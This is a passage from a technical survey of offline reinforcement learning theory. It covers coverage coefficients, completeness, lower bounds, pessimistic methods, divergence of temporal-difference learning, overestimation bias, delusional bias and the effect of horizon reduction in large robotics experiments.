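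4. An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so each of the two errors in step 1 averages at most √C · ‖Q̂ − Q*‖_μ. Hence

regret ≤ 2√C · ‖Q̂ − Q*‖_μ / (1−γ)

The maximum-norm bound for the same greedy step was 2ε/(1−γ), where ε is the largest error. Here, √C times the average error replaces ε, where C is the coverage coefficient. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

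In the earlier machine example, the data were 50% good, 49% worn and 1% broken, and the estimate was wrong by 5 only for a broken machine, giving a weighted error of 0.5. The policy "always run" breaks the machine after two steps, so the machine is broken for 81% of the discounted time. Counting only states, the policy's coverage coefficient is 0.81/0.01 = 81, and the estimate's root-mean-square error under this policy is exactly √81 × 0.5 = 4.5. Under the policy that repairs a worn machine, the machine is good for 53% of the discounted time and worn for 47%, so the coefficient is 1.05.

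### Coverage of every policy

The classical results take the worst case over all policies because nobody knows in advance which policy the learner will end up with. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, credit the earliest version of this approach to Munos's 2003 work on approximate policy iteration. That version requires the probability of reaching a state in any single transition to be at most C times the probability of that state appearing in the data.

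This condition is very strict when transitions are certain. If the data cover N states evenly, one certain transition is enough to make C equal to N. That happens even when every action merely permutes the states, so that a policy starting from an even spread always keeps an even spread. Munos's 2007 analysis instead looks at where policies can be after m steps. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of being in a state after m steps, under any sequence of policies, and that state's share of the data. The new coefficient averages these ratios with weights (1−γ)²mγ^(m−1), which sum to 1 and are largest when m is near the effective horizon. If every round of approximate value iteration has an average error of at most ε, the regret in the limit is at most

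2γ · C^(1/p) · ε / (1−γ)²

with p = 1 for average absolute errors and p = 2 for root-mean-square errors. The left side is an average over a chosen distribution of starting states.

On the chain, the older coefficient is N. But Munos shows that c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m, because probability mass can build up at an end of the chain only gradually. At γ = 0.9, the averaged coefficient is therefore at most 18.1 for a chain of any length. With 10,000 states, the bound on regret is 180 × 18.1 × 0.0002 = 0.65, instead of 90.

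Munos also identified the ideal training distribution for judging a policy by its Bellman residual. Half of it comes from the states the policy visits and half from the states the optimal policy visits, which reduces the coefficient to 1. Running the policy provides samples for the first half, but sampling the second requires already knowing the optimal policy, so Munos suggests using a roughly uniform distribution or random exploration for that half.

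Munos and Szepesvári extended this analysis to infinitely many states and to finite samples from a simulator. They also compared drawing fresh samples in every round with reusing a single set. Reuse makes the errors of different rounds depend on each other, but Munos and Szepesvári found no serious loss from this, and when γ is close to 1, reuse can reach the same error with fewer samples. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) proved a bound of the same form for policy iteration, where ε is the largest average Bellman residual of any round.

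### Rare states and late rounds

In 2010 Farahmand and colleagues replaced the largest ratio by an average one. Their step from ν to μ uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_ν[e] = E_μ[(ν/μ) · e] ≤ √(E_μ[(ν/μ)²]) · ‖e‖_μ

Under the new coefficient, a state with a very high ratio counts only in proportion to its share of the data. The paper illustrates this with a chain of 1,000 states, evenly spread data, and one policy that starts between states 400 and 600 and drifts to state 1. As the policy's visits concentrate on one of N states, the largest ratio approaches N (here 1,000), while the new coefficient approaches √N (about 32).

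This comparison overstates the gain, because the bound for root-mean-square errors uses the square root of the older coefficient, and √1,000 is also about 32. Farahmand and colleagues nevertheless infer that the final bound improves from order √N to order N^(1/4). That cannot hold for a policy that ends up in one state. If the estimate is wrong by 1 in that state alone, its root-mean-square error is 1/√N, but the error in the state the policy reaches is 1, which is √N times as large. The new coefficient does help when the policy visits the poorly covered state only occasionally. Suppose the policy spends 1% of its time in one of the 1,000 states and the rest evenly across the others. The largest ratio is then 10, whose square root is 3.2, while the new coefficient is 1.04.

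Their bound also keeps each round's error separate, whereas Antos and colleagues used the error of the worst round. The weights on these errors shrink by powers of γ going back in time, as they do in the maximum norm, so late errors dominate here too. Farahmand and colleagues therefore tested whether drawing more samples in later rounds helps. They used a chain of 100 states with two actions and stored a separate value for each state. Every 20 iterations, the learner threw away its samples and drew new ones. One version drew the same number each time, while the other drew few at first and increasingly more later, with almost the same total. The growing schedule gave clearly more accurate values.

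### A class that does not contain its own updates

Coverage limits how much an error matters after it occurs, while the size of the error depends on what the function class can represent. The regression in round k estimates T Q_k, so if the class has no function close to T Q_k, the round produces an error that no amount of data removes. This can happen even if the class contains Q*, a condition called realizability. Completeness rules it out by requiring that the Bellman update of every function in the class also belong to the class.

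*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) contains a two-state problem that can illustrate failure. State A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives reward r at every step forever. The learner estimates the value of B as θ and the value of A as γθ, so it has only one number to learn. The true values fit this form exactly, with θ = r/(1−γ). For r = 1 and γ = 0.9, they are 10 for B and 9 for A.

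If θ starts at 0, the Bellman update gives A the value 0 and B the value 1, but the class requires A to be worth 0.9 times as much as B. No θ fits both values, and the same problem arises from every starting θ except the correct one. The regression has to compromise, and the result depends on how the data are split between A and B. If all the data come from B, the error in θ shrinks by 10% per round, as it would with exact updates. If 99% come from A, it shrinks by only 0.12% per round, and new errors in θ can accumulate to 812 times their size instead of 10 times. A learner with a separate value for each state would not have this problem, because fitting A would not affect the value of B.

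Munos and Szepesvári use the inherent Bellman error to measure how far Bellman updates can fall outside the function class. It is the greatest distance from the update of any function in the class to the nearest function in the class. They point to small problems where this error is infinite and the estimates diverge, even though the class contains the optimal values.

Adding functions to a class always makes realizability easier to satisfy, but it can break completeness. The class that contains only Q* is complete, because T leaves Q* unchanged. If another function is added, the class stays complete only if it also contains that function's update, the update of that update, and so on. Some classes sort states into groups and give each group one value per action. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that such a class is complete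 only if all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

When completeness does hold, the guarantee is fairly strong. Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration with a finite class F loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, with probability 1 − δ, after enough rounds on a sample of order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1−γ)⁴)

Halving the loss requires four times as much data. For the same loss, doubling C doubles the data required, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. If completeness holds only approximately, an extra error term appears that grows with the violation.

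### Problems that stay hard

Several lower bounds, which apply to every possible algorithm, largely rule out removing these conditions with a better proof or a better algorithm.

Chen and Jiang first show that a good function class cannot make up for poor coverage. They use a tree in which each action leads down a different branch. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that gives it slightly more often. With two actions and a depth of 10 there are 1,024 leaves, so any data distribution gives some leaf less than 0.1% of the data. At a depth of 100 there are about 10³⁰ leaves. The learner has to find the better leaf by trial, even if it can choose which data to collect and has function classes that satisfy both realizability and completeness. Coverage therefore depends on the problem as well as the data. Some large problems do allow good coverage. For example, if camera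 images come from a small number of hidden positions, some data distribution has a coefficient no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions.

Data that cover every feature well are enough for ordinary regression, but not for estimating a policy's value as a weighted sum of features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that evaluating a policy from such data can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, with d features and H steps, even when the features can represent the value of every policy exactly.

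With d = 8, each level of the example has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and a special state, which does not. The special state's value is half the sum of the four ordinary states' values for one of the actions. If all four estimates are too high by 0.01, the special state's estimate is too high by 0.02. In the level above, that action leads from every ordinary state to this special state, so the estimates for those ordinary states are also too high by 0.02, and the estimate for that level's special state is too high by 0.04. The error doubles at each level, so over 20 levels it grows by a factor of about a million, and the learner needs on the order of 10¹² samples in a problem with only 100 states.

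With discounting, the two-state problem shows that data can cover the features without covering the states. If all the data come from A, they cover the only feature, since A's feature has the value γ, but they contain no information about r. Amortila and colleagues point out that even infinite data from A cannot determine either state's value.

In these examples, the data leave out some states. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability is insufficient even when the coverage coefficient is small, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their problems have two actions, a coverage coefficient of at most 16, and a class of two functions that contains the action values of every policy. Yet with S states, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible value. The cube root grows slowly,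 but S^(1/3) is still enormous when the states are images or texts. The action gap stays constant in these problems, so a wide gap doesn't prevent the loss.

The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach. These states create spurious correlations with the states that matter. Their other theorem shows that even if the data include only what some policy has collected, the required sample size still grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

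### Realizability with stricter coverage

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) gives an algorithm that does not need completeness. It instead requires data that include every action often enough in every state, and the strict coverage condition from 2003, which limits every transition.

The algorithm compares candidate value functions in pairs. For candidates f and f′, it groups state-action pairs that have nearly the same value under f and nearly the same value under f′. Functions that are constant on these groups form a small class that contains close approximations of both candidates. Fitting this class only averages the targets within each group, so the update remains a contraction in the maximum norm. If f′ is Q*, the fitted update leaves only Q* unchanged, so a wrong f can be detected because the update changes it. The algorithm scores each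 candidate by its largest change across all its comparisons and picks the one with the lowest score. Comparisons between two wrong candidates do no harm, because every wrong candidate is also compared with Q*.

The sample size is now of order C² · ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), so halving the loss takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. The algorithm also has to compare every pair of value functions, which is impractical for training a neural network but feasible for choosing among a few trained value functions. The coverage condition rules out many problems, because a state that some action reaches with certainty must make up at least 1/C of the data, so there can be at most C such states.

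### Pessimism

The guarantees for fitted iteration need coverage of every policy because a greedy learner is drawn to whatever its estimates overrate, and large overestimates are most likely where data are scarce. A pessimistic learner penalises actions that the data cover poorly. In one version, it computes for each policy π the lowest value L(π) that is consistent with the data, and picks the policy π̂ for which this is highest. Let J(π) be a policy's true value from the start, and suppose that L(π) never exceeds it. For any comparison policy π′,

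J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π′)

so the regret against π′ is at most J(π′) − L(π′). This is the amount by which the learner underrates π′, and it is small if the data cover π′ well. Coverage of other policies does not enter, because a poorly covered policy has a low L and can win only if it is at least that good in truth.

Suppose the data are compatible with any value from 0 to 5 for a broken machine. If a greedy learner's fit happens to give 5, it values running a worn machine at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, above the 4.74 for repairing it, so it runs the machine and breaks it. A pessimistic learner uses 0, values running at 1, and repairs the machine, which is a policy the data cover well. But if the best policy is rare in the data, a pessimistic learner underrates it and may settle for a worse policy that the data cover better.

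For linear estimates, *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a method that picks, among the parameters compatible with the data, those that give the starting state the lowest value. It reports a 2024 result by Golowich and Moitra for this method under completeness. Regret against a comparison policy shrinks as 1/√n with n samples and grows in proportion to the sum of the number of steps and that policy's coverage coefficient.

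Whether coverage of one good policy is enough depends on what the function class can represent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) observed that earlier work had relaxed either the coverage requirement or completeness, but never both. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved that completeness with relaxed coverage is not enough when the class is guaranteed to contain Q\* but not the action values of other policies.

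In the example, the learner first chooses between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher average reward. Each leads through one of many intermediate states to a final choice, at A or at B. The better first action leads to B, where the data include the best final action. At A, the best final action is one of two that never appear in the data. Both routes have the same optimal value after the first step, so Q* cannot be used to tell them apart. The data consist of separate transitions, and the learner can connect a first action to A or B only if the same intermediate state appears in two of them. With S states, this takes on the order of √S samples. Otherwise, the learner must detect the small difference Δ between the average rewards of the first actions, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. The learner can narrow Q* down to a few candidates and still not know which policy is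 safe, even though the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy is at most 2 throughout.

Liu and colleagues therefore split the regret into an error in estimating values and a loss from deciding under the remaining uncertainty. Completeness helps with the estimation. For the decision, it's enough that the optimal action has a clearly higher value than any other in every state, or that the objective penalizes moving away from a given reference policy. With such a penalty, the sample size they need grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the best earlier result. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee with function approximation for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

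## When do value estimates diverge or come out too high?

The bounds so far assume that a fixed ε limits the error in every round. But when a learner fits new estimates to old ones, the errors can grow with the estimates, and then no fixed ε bounds them. Errors that stay small can also do harm if they all have the same sign, and taking a maximum over actions biases them upwards.

### Two states and one weight

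Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a two-state example of divergence in 1996. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner estimates both values with one weight, w, giving state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Setting w = 0 makes both estimates exact.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the weight after each observed transition. It takes the target r + γV̂(s′), subtracts the current estimate V̂(s), and changes the weight by this difference times a step size α times the state's feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. On a move from state 1 to state 2, the difference is 2γw − w, so

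w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = (1 + α(2γ − 1)) · w

If γ is above 1/2, the factor exceeds 1 and repeated updates make w grow without limit. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a weight of 10 grows to 10.98 after one update, 12.06 after two, and about 115,000 after a hundred. Each update moves state 1's estimate towards state 2's, but the shared weight moves state 2's estimate twice as far. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

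Updates on state 2 pull w back towards 0, but weakly. At γ = 0.99, an update on state 1 raises w by 0.98αw, and an update on state 2 lowers it by 0.04αw, so w grows on average when more than about 4% of the updates are on state 1. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is a third. A learner that followed the transitions would spend almost all its time in state 2, and w would shrink to 0.

The estimates can still diverge when each round solves the whole regression. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy weighted the two states equally and fitted w by least squares to the updated values, which are 2γw for both states. The best new w is 6γ/5 times the old one, so the estimates diverge when γ exceeds 5/6. The inequality behind the classical bound still holds in every round, but the fit misses state 1's target by 0.8γ|w|, which grows with |w|. The function class contains the true values, but its inherent Bellman error is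 infinite.

### Why on-policy data prevents this

Data are on-policy if they contain each state as often as the policy under evaluation visits it in the long run. Otherwise they are off-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with a weighted sum of fixed features converges on on-policy data, under mild conditions on the features, the step sizes and the transitions. The central step uses the weighted norm ‖f‖_ρ, where ρ is the policy's long-run distribution of states:

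1. Let f be the difference between two value estimates. The Bellman update for the policy turns it into γ · E[f(s′)], the discounted average over next states.
2. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the squared norm of the new difference is at most γ² times the average of f(s′)².
3. If s has distribution ρ, so does s′, because the long-run frequencies stay the same from one step to the next. That average is therefore ‖f‖²_ρ, and the update shrinks differences by at least the factor γ.
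4. Regression on the same data projects onto the function class in the same norm, which never increases a distance. The update and the regression together are still a contraction.

This removes the mismatch of norms described in the first section. In the two-state example, step 3 fails if all the data come from state 1, because the next state then always has zero weight in the norm.

The estimate V̂ at which TD learning settles need not be the best fit to the true values V^π. Write ΠV^π for that best fit. Since V̂ is what remains unchanged by the contraction, its distance from ΠV^π is at most γ times its distance from V^π. Adding the error of the best fit and rearranging gives a total error of at most 1/(1−γ) times the best fit's. A variant called TD(λ) averages over targets that use more of the observed rewards before falling back on an estimate. At λ = 0 the target uses one reward, and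 at λ = 1 it uses all of them and no estimate. The general bound is

‖V̂ − V^π‖_ρ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) · ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_ρ

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a sharper version, which replaces the denominator with √((1−γ)(1+γ−2λγ)) and lowers the first two factors to 7.1 and 2.4. The bound gets smaller as λ rises, but in many earlier experiments learning was often faster with λ below 1.

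The theorem covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy. If the learner keeps switching to the greedy policy, it can still cycle through the same policies, as in Bertsekas's example.

### Three ingredients

The two-state example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three stops the divergence in this example. If each state has a separate value, an update on state 1 does not change the value of state 2. If the learner uses complete observed returns as targets, the target is always 0 and w shrinks towards 0. If the data are on-policy, the theorem applies.

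*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses the triad to explain why two cases turned out differently. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, combined bootstrapping with a neural network and learned successfully from games played by the policy it was evaluating. In Baird's 1995 counterexample, the policy being evaluated moves from each of five outer states to one inner state, but the data cover all six states evenly, and the weights of a linear value estimate grow without bound. The survey's claim that any two of the ingredients are safe together is too strong, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear function class with which TD learning diverges even on on-policy data. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could do the same.

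Off-policy data can make TD learning diverge, but do not always do so. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter version of the 1997 paper, that for every sampling distribution other than the on-policy one, TD learning diverges for some problem and some set of features.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three ingredients: a neural network, a Bellman target and a store of past transitions that may not match the current policy. Practitioners usually compute the targets with a target network, an older copy of the weights that they refresh occasionally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the learner finishes each fit before refreshing the copy, the method is fitted value iteration, which can also diverge. In the lecture note's version of the two-state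 problem, 99% of the data comes from state 1, and each refresh multiplies w by 1.94 at γ = 0.99.

Other remedies change the direction of the update. Baird proposed following the gradient of the squared Bellman residual, which accounts for the target changing with the weights. For the transition out of state 1, this multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ−1)², or 0.904 with the numbers above, so w shrinks. The method converges, but to a different solution from TD learning, and noise in the next state can bias it, as the first section showed. Gradient TD methods instead correct the update using a second set of weights that learns faster. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one of these methods, TDC(λ), converges on off-policy data.

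### The upward bias of the maximum

The update for the optimal policy takes a maximum over next actions, which can make value estimates too high even when they don't diverge. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* for a case where the next state has m equally good actions and each action's estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Each error is zero on average, but with two or more actions the largest error is positive on average, so the maximum tends to be too high.

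To find its average, rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. The largest of m such numbers is below x only if all of them are, which has probability x^m. Its density is therefore m·x^(m−1), and its average is the integral of m·x^m from 0 to 1, or m/(m+1). Scaling back gives 2ε · m/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1). The target discounts the next state's value, so on average it is too high by

γε(m−1)/(m+1)

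With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the upward bias is 0.81ε. (Keeping the highest-scoring of several language-model responses inflates the expected score in the same way.) The bias disappears if the action gap, the best action's lead over the others, exceeds 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large biases in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small ones in games with few good moves.

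Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states, where taking another maximum adds more. If every state has ten equal actions, the total bias is the sum of γ^k · 0.82ε over the steps k. With γ = 0.99, this is 7.7ε after ten steps, 51ε after a hundred and 81ε in the limit. The worst case for errors of size ε is ε/(1−γ) = 100ε, so errors that average to zero can produce about four-fifths of the worst-case distortion.

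Overestimating every value by the same amount would not change the greedy policy, but the bias is larger when more alternatives are close in value. Suppose one action leads to a state with ten options truly worth 5 each, another leads to a state with a single option worth 5.5, and ε = 1. The estimated value of the first state averages 5.82, so the learner tends to choose the worse action.

Thrun and Schwartz also studied tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so values should rise as the learner approaches it. The final step is worth 1, but with a bias of c per maximum, the step before it is estimated at γ(1 + c). If γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), the estimates rise with distance from the goal, and moving away looks better than reaching it. For ten actions and ε = 0.01, this happens when γ is above 0.992. Even if all the later values are correct, a single overestimate at the start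 of a 60-step path with five actions can put the values in the wrong order unless ε is below 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

They tested this on a simulated robot with five actions that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The best of six function approximators learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. A less successful network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1. The formula does not predict these amounts because errors in a trained network are neither uniform nor independent, but the failure at a high discount factor fits the analysis.

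### Corrections and what they cost

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), introduced, keeps two estimates and trains them on different samples. One picks the next action and the other supplies its value:

target = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

The error that made a* the highest-valued action under Q₁ does not affect Q₂, so selecting a* no longer inflates the value. However, Van Hasselt showed that the method can underestimate, because the action with the highest Q₁ value is sometimes a worse one, and the method then uses that action's lower value from Q₂. Each estimate also uses only part of the data.

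Many methods for continuous actions use the lower of two critics' values for the chosen action. Others train an ensemble of critics and use the average or minimum of their values. The table compares the average error in the next state's value under these methods, as a multiple of ε, when the critics' errors are independent and uniform. In the third row, the first critic picks the action.

| Value used for the next state | Ten equal actions | Two actions, one better by ε | One action |
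| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of one estimate | +0.82 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Lower of two critics | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| Maximum of the average of four critics | +0.44 | 0.00 | 0 |

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates almost removes the upward bias among ten equal actions, but it introduces a downward bias when there is only one action. At γ = 0.99, an error of −0.33ε per step can build up to −33ε. Underestimation is often safer than overestimation, as with the pessimistic methods of the previous section, but the learner may never try a good action that it underrates. Taking the minimum over more critics increases the downward bias. For a single action, the lowest of N estimates is too low by ε(N−1)/(N+1) on average, which mirrors Thrun and Schwartz's formula for overestimation. Averaging the estimates avoids the downward bias but needs more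 networks and leaves some of the upward bias.

All of these corrections rely on critics whose errors differ. Critics that share the same data and targets tend to have the same errors, and if their errors were identical, neither adding a second critic nor averaging several would change the estimate.

### Choices that no single policy can make

Errors can arise even without noise. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, identified one such error, which they call delusional bias. The update maximizes over actions separately in each next state, but if the function class is limited, there may be no weights whose greedy policy takes all of those actions.

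The example has four states in a row and no discounting. Advancing through all four earns 2 at the end. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3 and leads to state 4 with probability 0.1; otherwise the episode ends. Stopping in any other state ends the episode with no reward. In states 2 and 3, the estimated value of stopping is 0, and the estimated value of advancing is 0.8θ in state 2 and −θ in state 3, where θ is a shared weight. A greedy policy can therefore advance in state 2 only if θ is positive and in state 3 only if θ is negative, so it cannot advance in both. The best greedy policy stops in state 1 and advances if it lands in state 4, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

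Q-learning with 50% random exploration settles instead on a policy worth 0.3, with θ = −0.235. At this weight, advancing from state 3 has an estimated value of 0.235, so the target for advancing from state 2 is also 0.235. Raising the estimate for state 2 towards this target increases θ, which lowers the estimates for advancing in states 3 and 4. In state 4, the estimate is 0.235 for advancing and 0.279 for stopping, so the policy stops and misses the reward of 2. If the update for state 2 instead uses an action in state 3 that the same policy could take, Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.5.

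Delusional bias can also make estimates diverge. Lu and colleagues describe an example with two states, no rewards and a single weight. While the weight is positive, the greedy policy always stays in its current state, but an exploratory switch to the other state brings that state's high estimate into the update. With 10% exploration, the weight grows without limit when γ exceeds 0.979. Using data from a policy close to the greedy one is therefore not enough to keep Q-learning from diverging.

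In another of their examples, a shorter horizon gives a better policy. The function class can only represent policies that take the same action everywhere. Always taking action A earns 1.9, and always taking action B earns 2. Taking A and then B would earn 2.1, but no policy in the class can do this. A learner trained with γ = 1 still credits A with 2.1, and ends up with the policy that earns 1.9. Training with γ = 0 ignores the second step and finds the policy that earns 2. Double Q-learning does not help, because the problem contains no randomness for it to correct.

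Lu and colleagues' remedy stores several values for each action, pairs each value with the set of weights that can produce it, and discards combinations that no weights allow. The exact version finds the best policy that the class can express. On a 4 × 4 grid with four random features, standard methods produced policies with zero value in nine of ten trials, while the new method came close to the optimum. Its estimates can have larger Bellman residuals than those of standard methods because it does not fit unattainable values.

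The consistency check is fast for linear estimates but NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Lu and colleagues suggested approximations for large problems and left open how common delusional bias is in practice. A larger network can express more combinations of choices, but no network of fixed size can express them all.

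## Do errors accumulate over long tasks in deep networks?

The worst cases in the earlier sections need errors that line up from one state to the next, and it isn't obvious that trained neural networks make such errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined the deadly triad in deep Q-networks in 2018. In 2019, Fu and colleagues compared learned values with exact ones, but only on small problems, where large networks performed well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the task, first on an artificial problem and then on simulated robots.

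### A combination lock

The artificial problem is a row of states with two actions. One action moves the learner a step forward and the other sends it back to the first state. Which action does which varies at random from state to state, so the network has to memorise the right one for every state. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the last state, and there is no discounting, so a state's value is minus the number of steps left. Choices near the start hardly affect the total reward. With 4,096 states, the right first action is worth −4,095 and the wrong one −4,096.

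Park and colleagues compared two forms of Q-learning on a combination-lock task, using data that covered the states and both actions evenly. In ordinary one-step Q-learning, the training target is one reward plus an estimate of later rewards. The other version adds up 64 rewards before it uses an estimate. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster. Both learners fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

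A short calculation shows how a good fit can go with bad values. Let δ be the gap between a state's estimate and its target. On the path to the goal, the estimate is −1 plus the next state's estimate plus δ, and the true value is −1 plus the next state's true value. Subtracting one from the other gives

error in this state = error in the next state + δ

so a state's error is the sum of all the gaps between it and the goal. If every gap is 0.01 with the same sign, the first of 4,096 states is wrong by 41. A 64-step target skips 64 states at a time, which leaves 64 gaps and an error of 0.64. With random signs, the errors would typically be about 0.64 and 0.08.

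Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates improved the one-step learner little or not at all. The 64-step learner with the default network did much better.

The success rates probably make the 64-step learner look better than it is, because half of its training segments contain 64 right actions in a row and the other half contain 64 wrong ones. A wrong first action therefore appears to waste 64 steps instead of 1, which makes it much easier to tell from the right one. This distortion is a less likely explanation for the difference in value errors, because it would raise the 64-step learner's errors if it affected them at all.

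### What an n-step target changes

The n-step target for an action at time t is

r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) · r_{t+n−1} + γ^n · max over a of Q(s_{t+n}, a)

An n-step target adds n rewards from the data to one estimated value. Information about a goal T steps away therefore needs about T/n bootstraps to reach the start, instead of T. If the recorded actions after the first are optimal, each round also multiplies old errors by γ^n instead of γ, so an error of ε per round accumulates to at most ε/(1−γ^n). At γ = 0.999, 50-step targets lower this bound from 1,000ε to 20.5ε. The gain is smaller if ε rises, which can happen because a sum of 50 random rewards is noisier than a single one.

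When the recorded actions are poor, the target is biased, and more data of the same kind does not remove the bias. Suppose that an operator of the three-state machine ran it while it was good and then ran it again while it was worn. With γ = 0.9, the two-step target for the first action is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 1.9, where the last term is 0 because the machine is now broken. A one-step target uses the value of the best action for the worn machine and gives the correct value, 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26. In another recording, the operator repairs a good machine and then runs it. The two-step target for that repair is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4.74 = 4.74, so repairing a good machine looks better than running it, and a policy that always repairs a good machine never earns anything.

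### A billion transitions

For the robot experiments, Park and colleagues took the hardest tasks of OGBench, a set of simulated robotics problems, and made one of them harder. A robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. The learners trained only on recordings of scripted controllers moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. The largest datasets held a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. To isolate the difficulty of sequential decision-making, they gave the learners exact state descriptions instead of camera images and dropped goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

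None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. They generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recorded behaviour was of some use. The table gives success rates in percent with 100 million transitions. The one-step and n-step columns use the same actor-critic method, which penalises actions far from those in the data. The n-step column uses n = 50 for the cubes and the maze and n = 25 for the puzzles.

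| Task | One-step | n-step | Imitation | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 0 | 6 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 53 |

A hierarchical policy uses one network to pick a subgoal some steps ahead and another to pick the action that leads towards it. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues designed for this study, combines such a policy with n-step values. It generates 32 candidate subgoals by imitating the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

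With ten times more data, the one-step method still scored 16% on both puzzles. The n-step method rose from 21% to 36% on the larger puzzle and stayed at 71% on the smaller one. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21%, so methods that shorten the horizon did not always improve with more data. The n-step method also needed plenty of data. With only a million transitions, it scored 0% on the 20-button puzzle, where the one-step method scored 17%.

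Park and colleagues tried to improve the one-step method by enlarging its networks to as many as 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, and by using Transformers, more expressive policies, other learning rates and ten critics instead of two. Some changes helped on some tasks, but none helped as much across all the tasks as a shorter horizon. Minimising the Bellman residual directly, which Baird had proposed to prevent divergence, did not produce a useful policy.

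### Is accumulated error the cause?

Accumulated value errors cannot fully explain the failures on the eight-cube task. Imitation learning estimates no values, yet a hierarchical policy raised its success rate from 0% to 26%, while n-step values left the actor-critic method at 0%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the policy network. Even with perfect values, the network has to learn which small movement now serves a distant goal. This relationship becomes more complicated as the goal gets further away, so a nearby subgoal makes it simpler.

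Runaway overestimation is another possible explanation. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, trained one-step learners on the humanoid maze with a reward of −1 or 0 at every step, so no true value could be positive. In 14 of 15 runs the average estimate rose above zero, and the estimates reached magnitudes above 900. An n-step target would also dampen this runaway, because it multiplies the bootstrapped estimate by γ^n, so an improvement from n-step targets alone doesn't show whether the problem was accumulation or divergence. But Park and colleagues' actor-critic method still levelled off even though it kept its estimates between 0 and 1, which rules out a runaway of that size. In the lock, the one-step learner's training error stayed as small as the other learner's, which fits gradual accumulation better.

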